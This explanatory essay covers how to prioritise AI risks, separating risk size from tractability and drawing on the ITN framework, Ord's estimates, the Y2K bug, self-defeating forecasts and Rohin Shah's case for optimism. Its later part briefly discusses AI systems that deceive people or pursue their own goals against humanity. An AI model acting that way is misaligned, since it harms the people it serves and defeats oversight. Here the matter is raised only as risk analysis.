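# How likely an AI harm is and whether to work on it: the role of tractability

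## Two questions about an AI failure

People who assess the dangers of artificial intelligence estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and they decide whether more money or research to address it would be worthwhile. Tractability, roughly how easy it is to make progress on a problem, matters to the decision. It also affects the estimate, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes for bad ones.

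A failure mode is a particular way in which an AI system, or its use, leads to harm. Suppose failure mode A has a 20% probability over the next ten years, failure mode B has a 5% probability, and either would cause losses of $100 billion. Both are invented for this example. Another $10 million of preventive work would cut the probability of A from 20% to 19.9%, or the probability of B from 5% to 4%.

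A is the larger risk because it is four times as likely as B and would do the same damage. But $10 million is better spent on B, where it would lower the probability by one percentage point, compared with a tenth of a point for A. The work on B would save $1 billion on average, compared with $100 million for A. An insurer setting aside reserves against both should worry more about A, while a funder with $10 million to spend should choose B.

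### The height and the slope of the risk curve

Probability here is the chance that the harm happens within a stated period. Severity is how bad the harm would be, and loss, written L, is severity measured in dollars or lives. Multiplying probability by loss gives the expected loss, which is $20 billion for A and $5 billion for B. Engineers calculate risk the same way. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter, multiplies a yearly probability by damage in euros to get a risk in euros per year. The definition of risk in the European Union's AI Act, given in the European Commission's *Article 3*, combines the probability of harm with its severity but doesn't specify how.

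Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to multiplying probability by loss because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance whenever the products match. They preferred to list the possible scenarios, each with its own probability and consequence. Their objection doesn't affect the example, because A and B have equal losses. But a real failure mode might do a little damage or a great deal, so L has to be an average, which doesn't show how much the damage could vary.

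A probability is also incomplete unless one knows how much preventive work it is based on. Kaplan and Garrick gave the example of crossing the ocean, which is very risky in a rowboat but carries little risk on the Queen Elizabeth. They wrote risk as hazard divided by safeguards. Safeguards require money and skilled work, which together are called effort, written e.

The risk curve, P(e), is the probability of a harm as a function of the total effort put into preventing it. The curve normally falls as effort increases. (Kaplan and Garrick's "risk curve" is a different graph, which shows the probability of exceeding each level of damage.) For work that limits the damage without changing the probability, such as making backups, one can plot expected loss against effort and reason in the same way.

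Someone deciding whether to add effort starts at the point on the curve set by baseline effort, e₀, which is the effort that person expects others to make regardless of the decision. This assumes that others won't change their effort in response. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford who worked out much of the mathematics of choosing between problems, called this assumption "unresponsive funding". He noted that it can fail in either direction, since new work may attract other people's money or lead them to spend it elsewhere, but kept it as approximately correct.

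Two quantities follow from the curve and its baseline:

- Risk level = P(e₀) × L
- Marginal value = −P′(e₀) × L

P′(e₀) is the slope of the curve at baseline effort, and it has a minus sign in front because the curve falls. The risk level is the height of the curve times the loss, and it measures how large the risk is. The marginal value is the steepness of the curve times the loss, which is how much one more unit of effort reduces the expected loss. This is the quantity to use when deciding whether more work is worthwhile. For A, the height is 20% and the curve falls by 0.1 percentage points per $10 million; for B, the height is 5% and the curve falls by one percentage point per $10 million.

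The height does limit what effort can achieve, because a probability can't fall below zero. Even unlimited work could prevent at most $20 billion of expected loss on A and $5 billion on B. But a high curve can be almost flat at its baseline while a low one is steep, so the limit is a poor guide to how much the next $10 million will reduce expected loss. The slope also soon changes as effort grows.

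Recent surveys of experts address both questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about severity on the assumption that organisations and governments carry on as now and add no new measures aimed at AI. For 18 of 24 risks, the experts put the probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10% or more. These figures estimate how likely the harms are without new measures. *Expert Survey* (2025) ranked areas of research on AI reliability and security by importance multiplied by tractability, with a budget of $10 million in mind, which comes much closer to ranking them by how much further work would reduce the risk.

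The word "priority" can blur the distinction again. Cotton-Barratt's *Effective altruism as mining for gold* separates the total that the world ought to spend on a problem from the value of spending a little more on it now, which is its marginal value. If a small deposit of gold lies near the surface and a large one lies deep down, the first miner should go to the small deposit and the next ten to the large one, so which deposit has "priority" depends on who is asking. For one person or funder deciding what to work on next, the relevant ranking is by marginal value.

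### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Nobody has a reliable graph of P(e) for a serious AI failure mode, and guessing a slope outright is hard. A common way round this is to split the slope into three factors and guess each one separately. The EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an encyclopedia entry from the effective altruism community, gives their units:

- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
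- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in effort
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in effort ÷ extra unit of effort

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness cancels "percentage of the problem solved", which appears in the first two, and "percentage increase in effort", which appears in the last two. This leaves the good done per extra unit of effort, or marginal value. Cotton-Barratt conceded that the decomposition is mathematically trivial, but defended it by arguing that the parts are easier to interpret and measure than the whole.

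The same cancellation works on the risk curve. If "the problem" is the expected loss that remains at baseline effort, importance is proportional to the risk level, P(e₀) × L. Tractability is the percentage fall in the probability for each 1% rise in effort, −P′(e₀) × e₀ ÷ P(e₀), which economists would call an elasticity. Neglectedness is 1 ÷ e₀. Multiplying the three cancels P(e₀) and e₀, leaving −P′(e₀) × L. The size of a risk is therefore one of three factors in its priority.

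To put numbers on A and B, we need to know how much other people spend on preventing each. Suppose they spend $100 million on A and $25 million on B.

| | A | B | B as a multiple of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance (loss avoided per 1% of the problem solved) | $200 million | $50 million | ¼ |
| Tractability (% solved per 1% more effort) | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Neglectedness (% more effort per extra $1 million) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
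| Marginal value (loss avoided per extra $1) | $10 | $100 | 10 |

B is a quarter as important as A but four times as neglected, so its tenfold advantage in tractability makes it ten times better to work on overall. The tractability advantage equals the overall advantage only because of the spending figures. If others had spent $100 million on B as well, B would be forty times as tractable as A and equally neglected, but still ten times better to work on. Neither tractability nor size is therefore a measure of priority on its own.

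The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours turns these multiplications into sums in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Its scores are logarithmic, with two points for every factor of ten. B would score 1.2 points less than A for importance, 2 more for tractability and 1.2 more for neglectedness, so it would lead by 2 points overall. 80,000 Hours also warns that the result depends on where one draws the boundary of a problem. Malaria looks more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of it, and someone who wanted to could make almost any problem look better by redefining it. The boundary has to stay the same for all three factors, because otherwise their units don't cancel.

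The scheme came out of philanthropy. *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs* (Holden Karnofsky, 2013) described a search for causes that combined humanitarian significance, tractability and "room for more philanthropy". GiveWell Labs later became Open Philanthropy and is now the funder Coefficient Giving. The version with units dates from late 2014, when Cotton-Barratt was modelling research problems of unknown difficulty and found that the benefit of immediate investment was kB/z, where B is the benefit of a solution, z is the investment so far and k reflects the chance of success. B corresponds to importance, z to the inverse of neglectedness and k to tractability, although Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the three factors. When 80,000 Hours adopted the quantitative version, it replaced a qualitative score for "solvability", its name for tractability, with the share of a problem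 that doubling resources would solve, according to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*.

Other writers use the word more loosely, which affects the arithmetic. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which applies the three factors to AI safety research, treats tractability as the progress that additional resources would probably bring, without specifying a percentage increase in resources. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* uses a separate term, "absolute tractability", for the share of a problem that each extra dollar solves, which is tractability multiplied by neglectedness. Anyone who estimates absolute tractability and then adds points for neglectedness has counted neglectedness twice.

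Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* keeps the three criteria as rough indicators of cost-effectiveness, but the funder now gives significantly more weight to importance and somewhat less to tractability than it used to. It has found tractability hard to judge over the medium term, since a problem that looks hopeless in the second year of work may look solvable by the fifth. This is a reason to distrust estimates of tractability, but not to use the likelihood of a harm in their place.

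### Four faulty inferences

If a curve's height and slope are separate facts, an argument that infers one directly from the other is missing a step. Four such arguments are common.

1. *"It is fixable, so the risk is small."* A steep slope shows what effort would achieve if somebody made it. A failure mode with a 30% probability, which $10 million would halve, remains a 30% risk for as long as nobody spends the $10 million.

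2. *"The risk is large, so work on it first."* A and B are the counterexample. 80,000 Hours has a real one in ageing, which accounts for almost two thirds of global ill health and gets very little direct research. Many scientists think it very hard to solve, and that counts heavily against working on it now, though its size and neglect might still outweigh the difficulty.

3. *"Nothing can be done, so it is unlikely."* A flat curve can lie at any height. If no amount of money would move A from 20%, its probability would still be 20%.

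4. *"We can work on it, so it must be likely."* The drop from 5% to 4% makes B an excellent thing to pay for and leaves it, before anyone pays, with a 95% chance of never happening. A busy research programme against a failure mode may show only that the problem is convenient to study.

People can start from the fact that a problem is fixable and conclude either that the danger is slight or that it must be serious. Without further premises, that fact supports neither conclusion.

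The move from size to priority is the easiest of the four to make without noticing, because size is one of the factors. "P(doom)" is the usual shorthand for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that even a 1% chance of such a catastrophe this century would make AI the most important existential risk, since nuclear war, pandemics and other catastrophes each seem less likely than that. This may well be right as a comparison of size, but to show where the next researcher should go, the argument also needs a premise about how much that researcher could change in each field.

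Tractability is still relevant to a forecast, because other people may act on it. Suppose the $10 million remedy for B is public knowledge, and the companies that would bear most of the $100 billion loss have heard of it. One of them may well pay for it. A forecaster who said 5% after counting only existing efforts should then move some way towards 4%. The likely baseline has shifted to the right along the same curve, by an amount that depends on who knows about the remedy, who would pay for it and whether they would do so in time. Some published estimates already allow for such responses, and others deliberately leave them out.

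The company's purchase would also change the funder's decision. Once the company had paid to lower the probability of failure from 5% to 4%, the funder would have to estimate how much a second $10 million would lower it, which could be much less than another percentage point.

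## What a risk estimate assumes about future effort

Suppose failure mode B has a 5% probability if work continues as expected, 4% if another $10 million of work is done, and 9% if everyone stops work today. Three forecasters could agree on every technical fact about B and still give these three different probabilities, because each assumed a different amount of future work.

- *No further effort* gives 9%. The safeguards that people have already built stay in place, but nobody does any more work.
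- *Business as usual* gives 5%. Present efforts continue and nobody adds new ones.
- *All things considered* gives 4.4%, if the forecaster sees a 60% chance that a company will pay for the $10 million remedy. The sum is 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 5%.

The all-things-considered estimate is an average of heights on the risk curve, weighted by how likely each level of effort is:

all-things-considered estimate = Σ q(e) × P(e)

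The overall probability of harm is the average of its probabilities at each level of total effort e, weighted by q(e), the probability of that level. If extra effort has diminishing returns, this average is higher than the probability of harm at the average level of effort. A forecaster who is unsure whether people will respond strongly or hardly at all would therefore underestimate the risk by assuming an average response.

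Risk managers use a loosely similar pair of terms. Inherent risk is the risk before any controls, and residual risk is what remains once the controls are working. Inherent risk leaves out existing safeguards, whereas the no-further-effort estimate includes them and excludes only new work. Business as usual is close to residual risk under today's controls. A manager calculating the residual risk after a planned control usually assumes the firm will install it, while an all-things-considered forecaster has to estimate how likely that is.

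### Ord's estimates

The best-known all-things-considered estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, come from the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of such a catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, with unaligned AI contributing about one in ten. He wrote that these numbers already allow for substantial efforts to reduce the risks. Assuming business as usual would have given much higher numbers, which he thought would overstate the risk. He compared humanity's position to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expects people to remove before pulling the trigger. With six chambers, removing one bullet halves the total risk from one in three to one in six. The comparison doesn't show how much of that reduction is in the risk from AI.

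*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's caution that his numbers show only the right order of magnitude. A factor of two is well within that margin. Even so, the assumption about future effort shifts the estimate in a known direction, and comparing Ord's one in ten with a business-as-usual figure from an expert survey means comparing forecasts of different futures.

A risk estimate can fall because people have acted to reduce the risk or because new evidence has changed the estimate. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord illustrates both with climate change. Emissions are now heading for a level between the lower two of four standard pathways, well below the worst one, and he credits part of that to action against climate change. Scientists have also narrowed the likely range for climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, from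 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. That made extreme warming look less likely without changing how the climate behaves.

A funder who sees that a risk estimate has fallen needs to know whether prevention work or new evidence lowered it. If the work did, it has been effective and may have to continue. If new evidence did, the danger was always smaller than people thought, and past spending on prevention did not cause the fall.

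Effort can also shrink. The MacArthur Foundation supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, according to Ord, and then left the field. A risk estimate that assumed those grants would continue would have been too low. A "business as usual" assumption is cautious only if present efforts are likely to last.

### Predictions, warnings and sleepwalk bias

When someone says a disaster is coming, it is often unclear whether they are making a prediction or giving a warning. *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (Stefan Schubert, 2016) distinguishes the two. A prediction is what the speaker would bet on, so it should be an all-things-considered estimate. A warning describes what will happen unless people take appropriate action, which is closer to assuming business as usual. Schubert objects that people mix the two, and that the result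 is too pessimistic to be a good prediction.

Schubert calls the underlying error sleepwalk bias, the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster. His examples include Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, forecasts of environmental disaster and the year 2000 computer bug. The bias arises partly because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. Unconditional predictions may also move people more than conditional warnings do. People expect that some action will be taken, so "disaster unless we act" doesn't alarm them much, and a speaker who wants action has a motive to leave out "unless we act".

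Schubert concluded only that if people who study existential risk share this bias, they should lower their estimates somewhat. They have thought about the subject a good deal and may have overcorrected for the bias, and he thought it would be dangerous to cut back work on existential risk because of his argument.

Readers of the post replied with examples of disasters that people had failed to prevent. Europe's diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War. The Titanic took over two and a half hours to sink, which should have been long enough to fill the lifeboats. One reader said that traders took risks before the 2008 crisis because they trusted that the monetary authorities had solved the problem of recessions. Schubert asked whether these were cases of sleepwalking into disaster or cases in which observers had wrongly predicted that somebody would act. Only such wrong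 predictions count against a claim about bias in forecasting, and the traders of 2008 are the clearest example.

The exchange led Schubert to add conditions under which sleepwalking is more likely:

- the disaster arrives too fast for anyone to react;
- the people who could act can't easily observe it coming;
- they can see it, but more immediate concerns win;
- conflict or free-riding gets in the way;
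- the problem turns out to be technically harder than it looked.

He suggested that artificial general intelligence might be one of the dangers that are hard to observe. He guessed that forecasters don't distinguish enough between these dangers and others, so they expect too little sleepwalking in a few cases and too much in most.

Covid is a reason not to assume that people will respond strongly to a danger. Ord had written in *The Precipice* that a clear and present danger would unite people. In *The Precipice Revisited*, he reported that the unity lasted a few months before opinion polarised. He also reported that spending on defences against future pandemics was disappointing afterwards, without even the usual period of excessive caution.

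One commenter on Schubert's post proposed collecting a representative sample of past warnings and counting how many came true. This is very hard, partly because averted disasters and false alarms look the same in the record. In both cases, somebody gave a warning and nothing happened. Counting false alarms as averted disasters makes people look more responsive than they are. The sample may also miss problems that engineers fixed quietly, which would make people look less responsive than they are. It also couldn't include a warning of human extinction that came true.

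### The year 2000 bug

This sort of accounting can be hard even for a single well-documented case. Many old programs stored the year as two digits, so they couldn't distinguish 2000 from 1900, and in the late 1990s people feared that computers worldwide would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Estimates of worldwide spending on preparation range from about $300 billion (The Conversation, *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*) to as much as $500 billion (Quiggin 2005, *The Y2K scare*). In January 2000 there were hundreds of minor faults but no serious disruption.

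The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the $100 billion spent in the United States had been necessary. John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had been sceptical before the event, concluded that most of the money spent specifically on the bug was wasted.

America's quiet January can't settle this, because both sides would have expected it. Suppose an observer thought the bug was equally likely to be serious or trivial, and that American repairs had a 95% chance of preventing trouble if it was serious, while a quiet January was certain if it was trivial. The quiet January would then lower the observer's probability of a serious bug from 50% to about 49%.

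Countries that did less work are better evidence of how serious the bug was. Italy's official committee first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that with months to go only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. If a serious bug would have left Italy with a 30% chance of getting through January without trouble, then the lack of trouble there lowers the observer's probability that the bug was serious from 50% to 23%. Quiggin's main argument rested on such cases. Italy, much of eastern Europe and many small businesses had done little, and few had problems.

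Defenders of the spending had explanations. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that developing countries depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed. The Senate committee thought that countries which started late had learned from those ahead of them and had done more in the last two months than outsiders realised. It also thought they had often just set their computers' clocks back. If foreign work protected Italy well enough to give it an 80% chance of a quiet January even with a serious bug, the observer's probability that the bug was serious falls only to 44%.

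Quiggin found these explanations weak. Italy had many computers, and less advanced countries should have suffered more from a fault in old software. Borrowed knowledge could not have helped much if safety really depended on checking vast numbers of individual devices. If it did help, Australia could have borrowed it too.

Quiggin also had evidence from before 2000. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would come during 1999, as organisations entered their 2000 financial year, which implied about twice as many in 2000. No critical system failed in 1999, so by the same ratio none should be expected to fail in 2000. That reasoning is a little hasty, since some of those systems worked because people had already repaired them.

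Faults were also poorly reported. Firms had no incentive to publicise theirs, and 32 governments reported no incidents to the international monitoring centre even though reliable news services were describing some in those countries. The foreign comparison still suggests that much of the money probably achieved little. It is much weaker evidence about what would have happened to an American bank that made no repairs. Even Quiggin, who recommended fixing faults as they appeared, made an exception for a few critical systems.

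The risk estimate fell partly because of new evidence, not just repairs. According to the Senate committee, projections in late 1998 and early 1999 were that 2–3% of embedded chips would fail, but tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the rate at 0.001%. Most of the chips expected to fail had never been in danger. The committee defended the spending based on what it knew in 1998 and early 1999, while Quiggin thought the evidence available by then favoured the cheaper approach. He noted that officials who recommended full repairs took little personal risk, because they could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong.

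### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The computing magazine Communications of the ACM suggested that there could have been serious disruption if media hype had not stimulated so much progress in the final half-year. If that is right, the predictions of disaster helped prevent it.

Suppose that announcing a probability p for some disaster makes the true probability 0.6 − 0.5p, because people take more precautions when the announced figure is higher. If a forecaster announces 0.6, those precautions lower the true probability to 0.3, so the forecast is wrong. Announcing 0.3 would also be wrong, since the true probability would then be 0.45. The only accurate forecast is 0.4, the solution to p = 0.6 − 0.5p.

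The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* claims that some forecasts of this kind can't be accurate because each announcement changes the probability being forecast. In these cases, a high forecast lowers the probability and a low one raises it. The example follows this pattern but still has an accurate forecast, so the pattern alone doesn't show that accurate forecasts are impossible.

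In 1954, economists worked out general conditions under which a public forecast can be accurate even when announcing it affects the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied public forecasts of a commodity's price, and Herbert Simon studied election polls that influence voters. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) sets out their shared argument. Let R(P) be the outcome when a forecaster announces P. The forecast is accurate if R(P) = P. Such a value exists if R is continuous, so that a small change in the announcement never makes the outcome jump, and if the values stay within bounds.

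Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers many quantities at once, but a single probability needs only a simple argument. The gap R(P) − P can't be negative when the forecaster announces 0 or positive when the forecaster announces 1, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. If the gap is continuous, it must therefore equal zero for some forecast, and that forecast is accurate.

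If people's response to a risk estimate changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no accurate estimate to announce. For example, a government might act only if the announced probability is at least 50%, and its action might cut the true probability from 70% to 10%. Any announcement below 50% then leaves the true probability at 70%, and any other announcement lowers it to 10%, so every announcement is wrong. A little uncertainty about whether the government will act makes an accurate announcement possible. If its chance of acting rises steadily from zero at an announced 40% to certainty at 60%, the true probability in that range is 1.9 − 3p, where p is the announced probability, and announcing 47.5% is accurate.

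Finding that number is hard. A forecaster who announced 50%, saw that it led to 40%, then announced 40% and kept adjusting this way would soon swing between 70% and 10%. To get it right the first time, the forecaster has to know all of R, including how much the public will believe the announcement. Palacio-Vera calls these requirements stringent and notes that forecasters may never find an accurate forecast even if one exists.

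Later work limited the result further. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modelled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) objected that Simon's proof depends on assumptions about society that no theorem can establish. The objection is partly right, since the proof assumes continuity, which is a claim about how people respond. But the theorem still holds in the many cases where they respond by degrees.

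How researchers respond to a forecast also depends on what they expect other researchers to do. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Researchers who join a field because they think everyone else is neglecting it are hermits, so a forecast that the field will be busy keeps them away. Trackers would join because of that forecast and help make it true. In Palacio-Vera's model, if the group includes enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe it.

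A forecaster who knows the accurate number may still have a reason to announce a different one. Under a common scoring rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the disaster happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the example where announcing p makes the true probability 0.6 − 0.5p, announcing 0.4 gives an expected penalty of 0.24. Announcing 0.425 lowers the true probability to 0.3875 and the expected penalty to about 0.2388. The second forecast is slightly wrong, but its expected penalty is lower because it makes the outcome easier to predict. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* describes this effect.

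Someone who cares more about preventing the disaster than about accuracy is more tempted to exaggerate, because announcing 0.6 leaves the true probability at 0.3, while the accurate announcement leaves it at 0.4. The advantage may not last, because people who notice repeated exaggeration will believe the next announcement less, which will change the formula.

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends publishing conditional forecasts, such as one probability if governments do nothing and another if they regulate strictly. The 2026 expert survey on AI risks similarly used two scenarios. Conditional forecasts let a forecaster warn and predict honestly at the same time, and may show that experts who seem far apart on AI are assuming different responses. They also tell a decision-maker roughly how much a response would achieve, provided that the forecaster has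 estimated the causal effect of regulation. Governments tend to regulate when things look bad, so the ordinary conditional probability of a disaster given strict regulation could be high even if regulation helps.

### Counting one's own work twice

An all-things-considered estimate can mislead the people whose future work it includes. Suppose that only one funder is likely to pay for the $10 million remedy for B, which would lower the probability of B from 5% to 4%. A forecaster who knows the funder's habits puts the chance of payment at 80%, so the estimate is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 5% = 4.2%. If the funder reads this, decides that B is already about as unlikely as the remedy could make it, and keeps the money, the probability becomes 5%.

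The funder has counted the same $10 million twice, first as a cause of the low estimate and then as spending that the low estimate makes unnecessary. The funder needs two probabilities, 5% without the payment and 4% with it. Neither can be worked out from the 4.2% estimate alone, because the estimate would be the same if the remedy were useless and the probability were 4.2% whether or not the funder paid.

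Ord's estimate of one in six can lead to the same mistake on a larger scale. It is one in six rather than one in three because it assumes people will respond to the risk, and someone who works on existential risk and relaxes after reading it withdraws part of that response. A single reader is a tiny part of the response and can reasonably take the rest as given. But if everyone relaxes for the same reason, the response won't happen. Some researchers have expected others to solve AI safety without extra help, and that forecast is also only as reliable as its assumptions about who keeps working.

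People can avoid the double count by estimating the risk at baseline effort, without their own contribution, and asking whether somebody else would do the work if they didn't. If they ignore that possibility, they make the opposite error and credit themselves with a reduction in risk that would have happened anyway.

### Forecasting one's own choices

Some philosophers think a funder should not use the probability of its own payment when deciding whether to pay, even though including it might seem to complete the forecast. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a decision-maker picks the act whose results look best, however probable that act was beforehand, so the probability does not affect the choice.

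Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, used a betting argument to reach a similar view. Suppose the funder prefers paying for the remedy to keeping the money, and somebody offers it a bet that returns $1 if it pays for the remedy. The funder should be willing to give anything up to $1 for the bet, since it can make sure it wins. If betting odds measure probability, the funder must then be certain that it will pay for the remedy. Keeping the money is no longer a real possibility, so there is nothing left to rule out using the principles of rational choice. Levi claimed only that such probabilities are useless to a person while she is deliberating, not that she contradicts herself by having them.

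In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the inference from bets to probabilities. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake worrying. Offering him the bet would therefore make him less likely to sleep. He adds that people have plenty of evidence about their own choices, including their past behaviour and which way they feel they are leaning.

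He also points out that when one event has no probability, events that depend on it may not have one either. If his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, and he can't assign a probability to going, he can't assign one to her worrying. The funder would have the same problem with B, which has a 4% probability if the funder pays and 5% if it doesn't. Without a probability of paying, the funder can't combine these into a single probability for B.

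That seems a drawback for someone who wants to forecast B, and Hájek has the better argument on this point. But the decision about the remedy needs only the two conditional probabilities, which Spohn and Levi do not object to. Hájek replies that some decision theories use probabilities of one's own acts. Those probabilities make no difference here, because the $10 million lowers B's probability by the same amount however likely the funder was to spend it.

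A funder's own later choices are harder to leave out of the estimate. Suppose that the remedy takes two payments of $5 million, a year apart, and that the first achieves nothing without the second. The funder has abandoned half of its past programmes after a year. If it treats the second payment as certain, it expects to prevent $1 billion of loss for $10 million, or $100 of loss per dollar spent. If it assumes a 50% chance of making the second payment, based on its record, it expects to prevent $500 million of loss for $7.5 million, or about $67 per dollar.

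Levi allows people to assign probabilities to acts they aren't currently deciding on, so if the funder leaves the second payment for next year, it could use its record to estimate how likely it is to make that payment. If it is deciding on both payments now, it faces the question Katia Vavova takes up in her reply to Hájek, whether people deciding what to do should take account of evidence about what they are likely to do. The funder could also sign a contract for both payments at the start, which would make its record matter much less.

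## When a fixable problem should count as a smaller risk

The $10 million remedy for failure mode B lowers B's probability only if a company or funder pays for it. People also have to notice the problem before it does damage, somebody has to try to fix it, the attempt has to work, and whoever runs the AI systems has to adopt the fix. The more likely all of this is, the more an available remedy should lower a forecast.

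### Four links between a remedy and a lower risk

One can write the steps as a chain of probabilities:

P(harm) = P(problem arises) × [1 − n × a × s × d]

A problem "arises" here if it would cause the harm when left alone. The four letters are:

- n, the probability that people notice the problem in time;
- a, the probability that someone attempts a fix, given that people have noticed;
- s, the probability that an attempt succeeds before the harm happens;
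- d, the probability that those who need the fix adopt it, given that it works.

Multiplying the four probabilities gives the chance that the whole chain holds, so the bracket is the chance that it breaks somewhere. Tractability affects the result mainly by raising s, because an attempt is more likely to succeed where progress is easier.

Suppose a problem has a 50% chance of arising, there is an 80% chance that someone tries to fix it, and there is a 70% chance that developers adopt a fix that works. A discovery then makes the problem much easier to solve, raising s, the chance that an attempted fix works, from 50% to 90%.

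| Chance of noticing in time (n) | Harm if s = 0.5 | Harm if s = 0.9 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 37.4% | 27.3% | 10.1 points |
| 0.2 | 47.2% | 45.0% | 2.2 points |

The discovery is the same in both rows, but it lowers the risk more than four times as much when people are likely to notice the problem. Even a remedy certain to work would leave the risk in the first row at about 25%, since there is only a 50% chance that the other three links all hold. An easy remedy should lower a forecast a good deal when the other links are strong, but very little when any of them is weak.

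Improving the least likely step usually helps most. If the chance of noticing (n) is 0.2 and the chance of success (s) is 0.5, raising n by ten percentage points would cut the chance of harm by 1.4 percentage points, while raising s by the same amount would cut it by less than 0.6.

An easy remedy can also make links other than the third more likely to hold, because more people will try a cheap, obvious fix and fewer companies will refuse it. If each of the four links has a probability of 0.9, the probability of harm falls to about 17%.

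The probabilities must be conditional, as defined above, or multiplying them gives the wrong answer. Suppose a chain has four links and two worlds are equally likely. Each link has a 0.9 chance of holding in one world and a 0.5 chance in the other. A forecaster who averages each link to 0.7 and multiplies gets a 24% chance that the whole chain holds. The correct figure is 36%, because the first link holding is some evidence of being in the easier world, where the other links are more likely to hold too. The forecaster would therefore put the chance of harm at 38% when it should be 32%.

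### Shah's reasons for expecting a fix

In August 2019 the research group AI Impacts interviewed Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. In the published interview, *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he very roughly estimated a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without further action on this risk by longtermists, who give great weight to how present choices affect the distant future.

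Most of Shah's reasons are arguments that the chain is strong. He gave the most weight to the argument that AI would improve gradually, so systems would first fail in survivable ways and developers would learn from the failures. He thought that extinction would almost certainly involve an AI deceiving people, and he would have been very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier system doing so on a smaller scale. He took the large amount of work on fairness that followed the discovery of unfair AI systems as a sign that researchers would then act. He also thought developers had good reason to be careful, because extinction would be as bad for them as for anyone else.

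He also expected more capable systems to be easier to understand, since they would come to use concepts that people use, such as deception or three-dimensional space. That would make problems easier to notice and fix. Finally, he questioned whether the problem would arise at all. In many classic arguments for AI risk, a system consists of a goal plugged into a general-purpose intelligence, and he doubted that future systems would separate so neatly into those two parts.

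Shah's overall estimate of 10% depends mostly on AI progress being gradual. He said that if AI went from below human level to far beyond it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at perhaps 70%, a figure he trusted even less than his others. The two estimates are consistent only if he gave such a leap a probability of about one in seven or less, because 70% of one in seven is 10%. Someone who thinks such a leap is more likely than that could accept all his other arguments and still put the overall risk well above 10%.

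The estimate covers only AI systems that pursue their own goals against people, and leaves out misuse and other ways AI could do lasting damage. It also assumes some further effort to reduce the risk. Shah imagined the AI safety field vanishing while its past work survived and conscientious researchers elsewhere kept correcting failures as they saw them. The estimate is therefore the level of risk without one group's future work, which is the figure longtermists as a group need to avoid counting their own work twice.

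He later guessed that longtermists' work would halve the risk from 10% to 5%, and that a surprisingly large extra push might get it only to 3% or 4%. Then he became more pessimistic about sudden leaps and raised his estimates to about 15% without longtermists' work and 9% with it. The remaining risk had nearly doubled, but the reduction he credited to longtermists had grown only from five points to about six.

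### The dispute over the newsletter

In early 2020 Shah summarised this interview and three others in his Alignment Newsletter, under the title *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*. The others were with Paul Christiano, Robin Hanson and Adam Gleave. Christiano also put the expected loss from AI at about a tenth of the future's value. Shah wrote that all four interviewees were fairly optimistic that existing machine-learning researchers would try to fix the problem as evidence of it accumulated.

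One reader took the title to mean that longtermists should care less about AI, and objected that a 10% chance of existential catastrophe called for far more resources. Shah replied that he was claiming "Longtermists currently overestimate the magnitude of AI risk", not that AI would definitely go well or that nobody should work on it. A commenter on *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* also thought a 10% chance of catastrophe was ample reason to enter the field.

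Shah had made a claim about the level of risk, but the reader took it as a claim about priority. Shah did see a connection between the two. He said that someone who accepted a shaky 10% estimate of the risk might decide that biosecurity or global governance deserved the effort more, though he hadn't checked. Which field deserves it more depends on how much the effort would achieve in each.

Only Hanson clearly argued for less work at present, mainly because he thought most effort would be wasted until researchers had a concrete design or a clearer problem to work on. He would have kept perhaps a hundred people on the subject in the meantime.

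### Superficial fixes, races and careless actors

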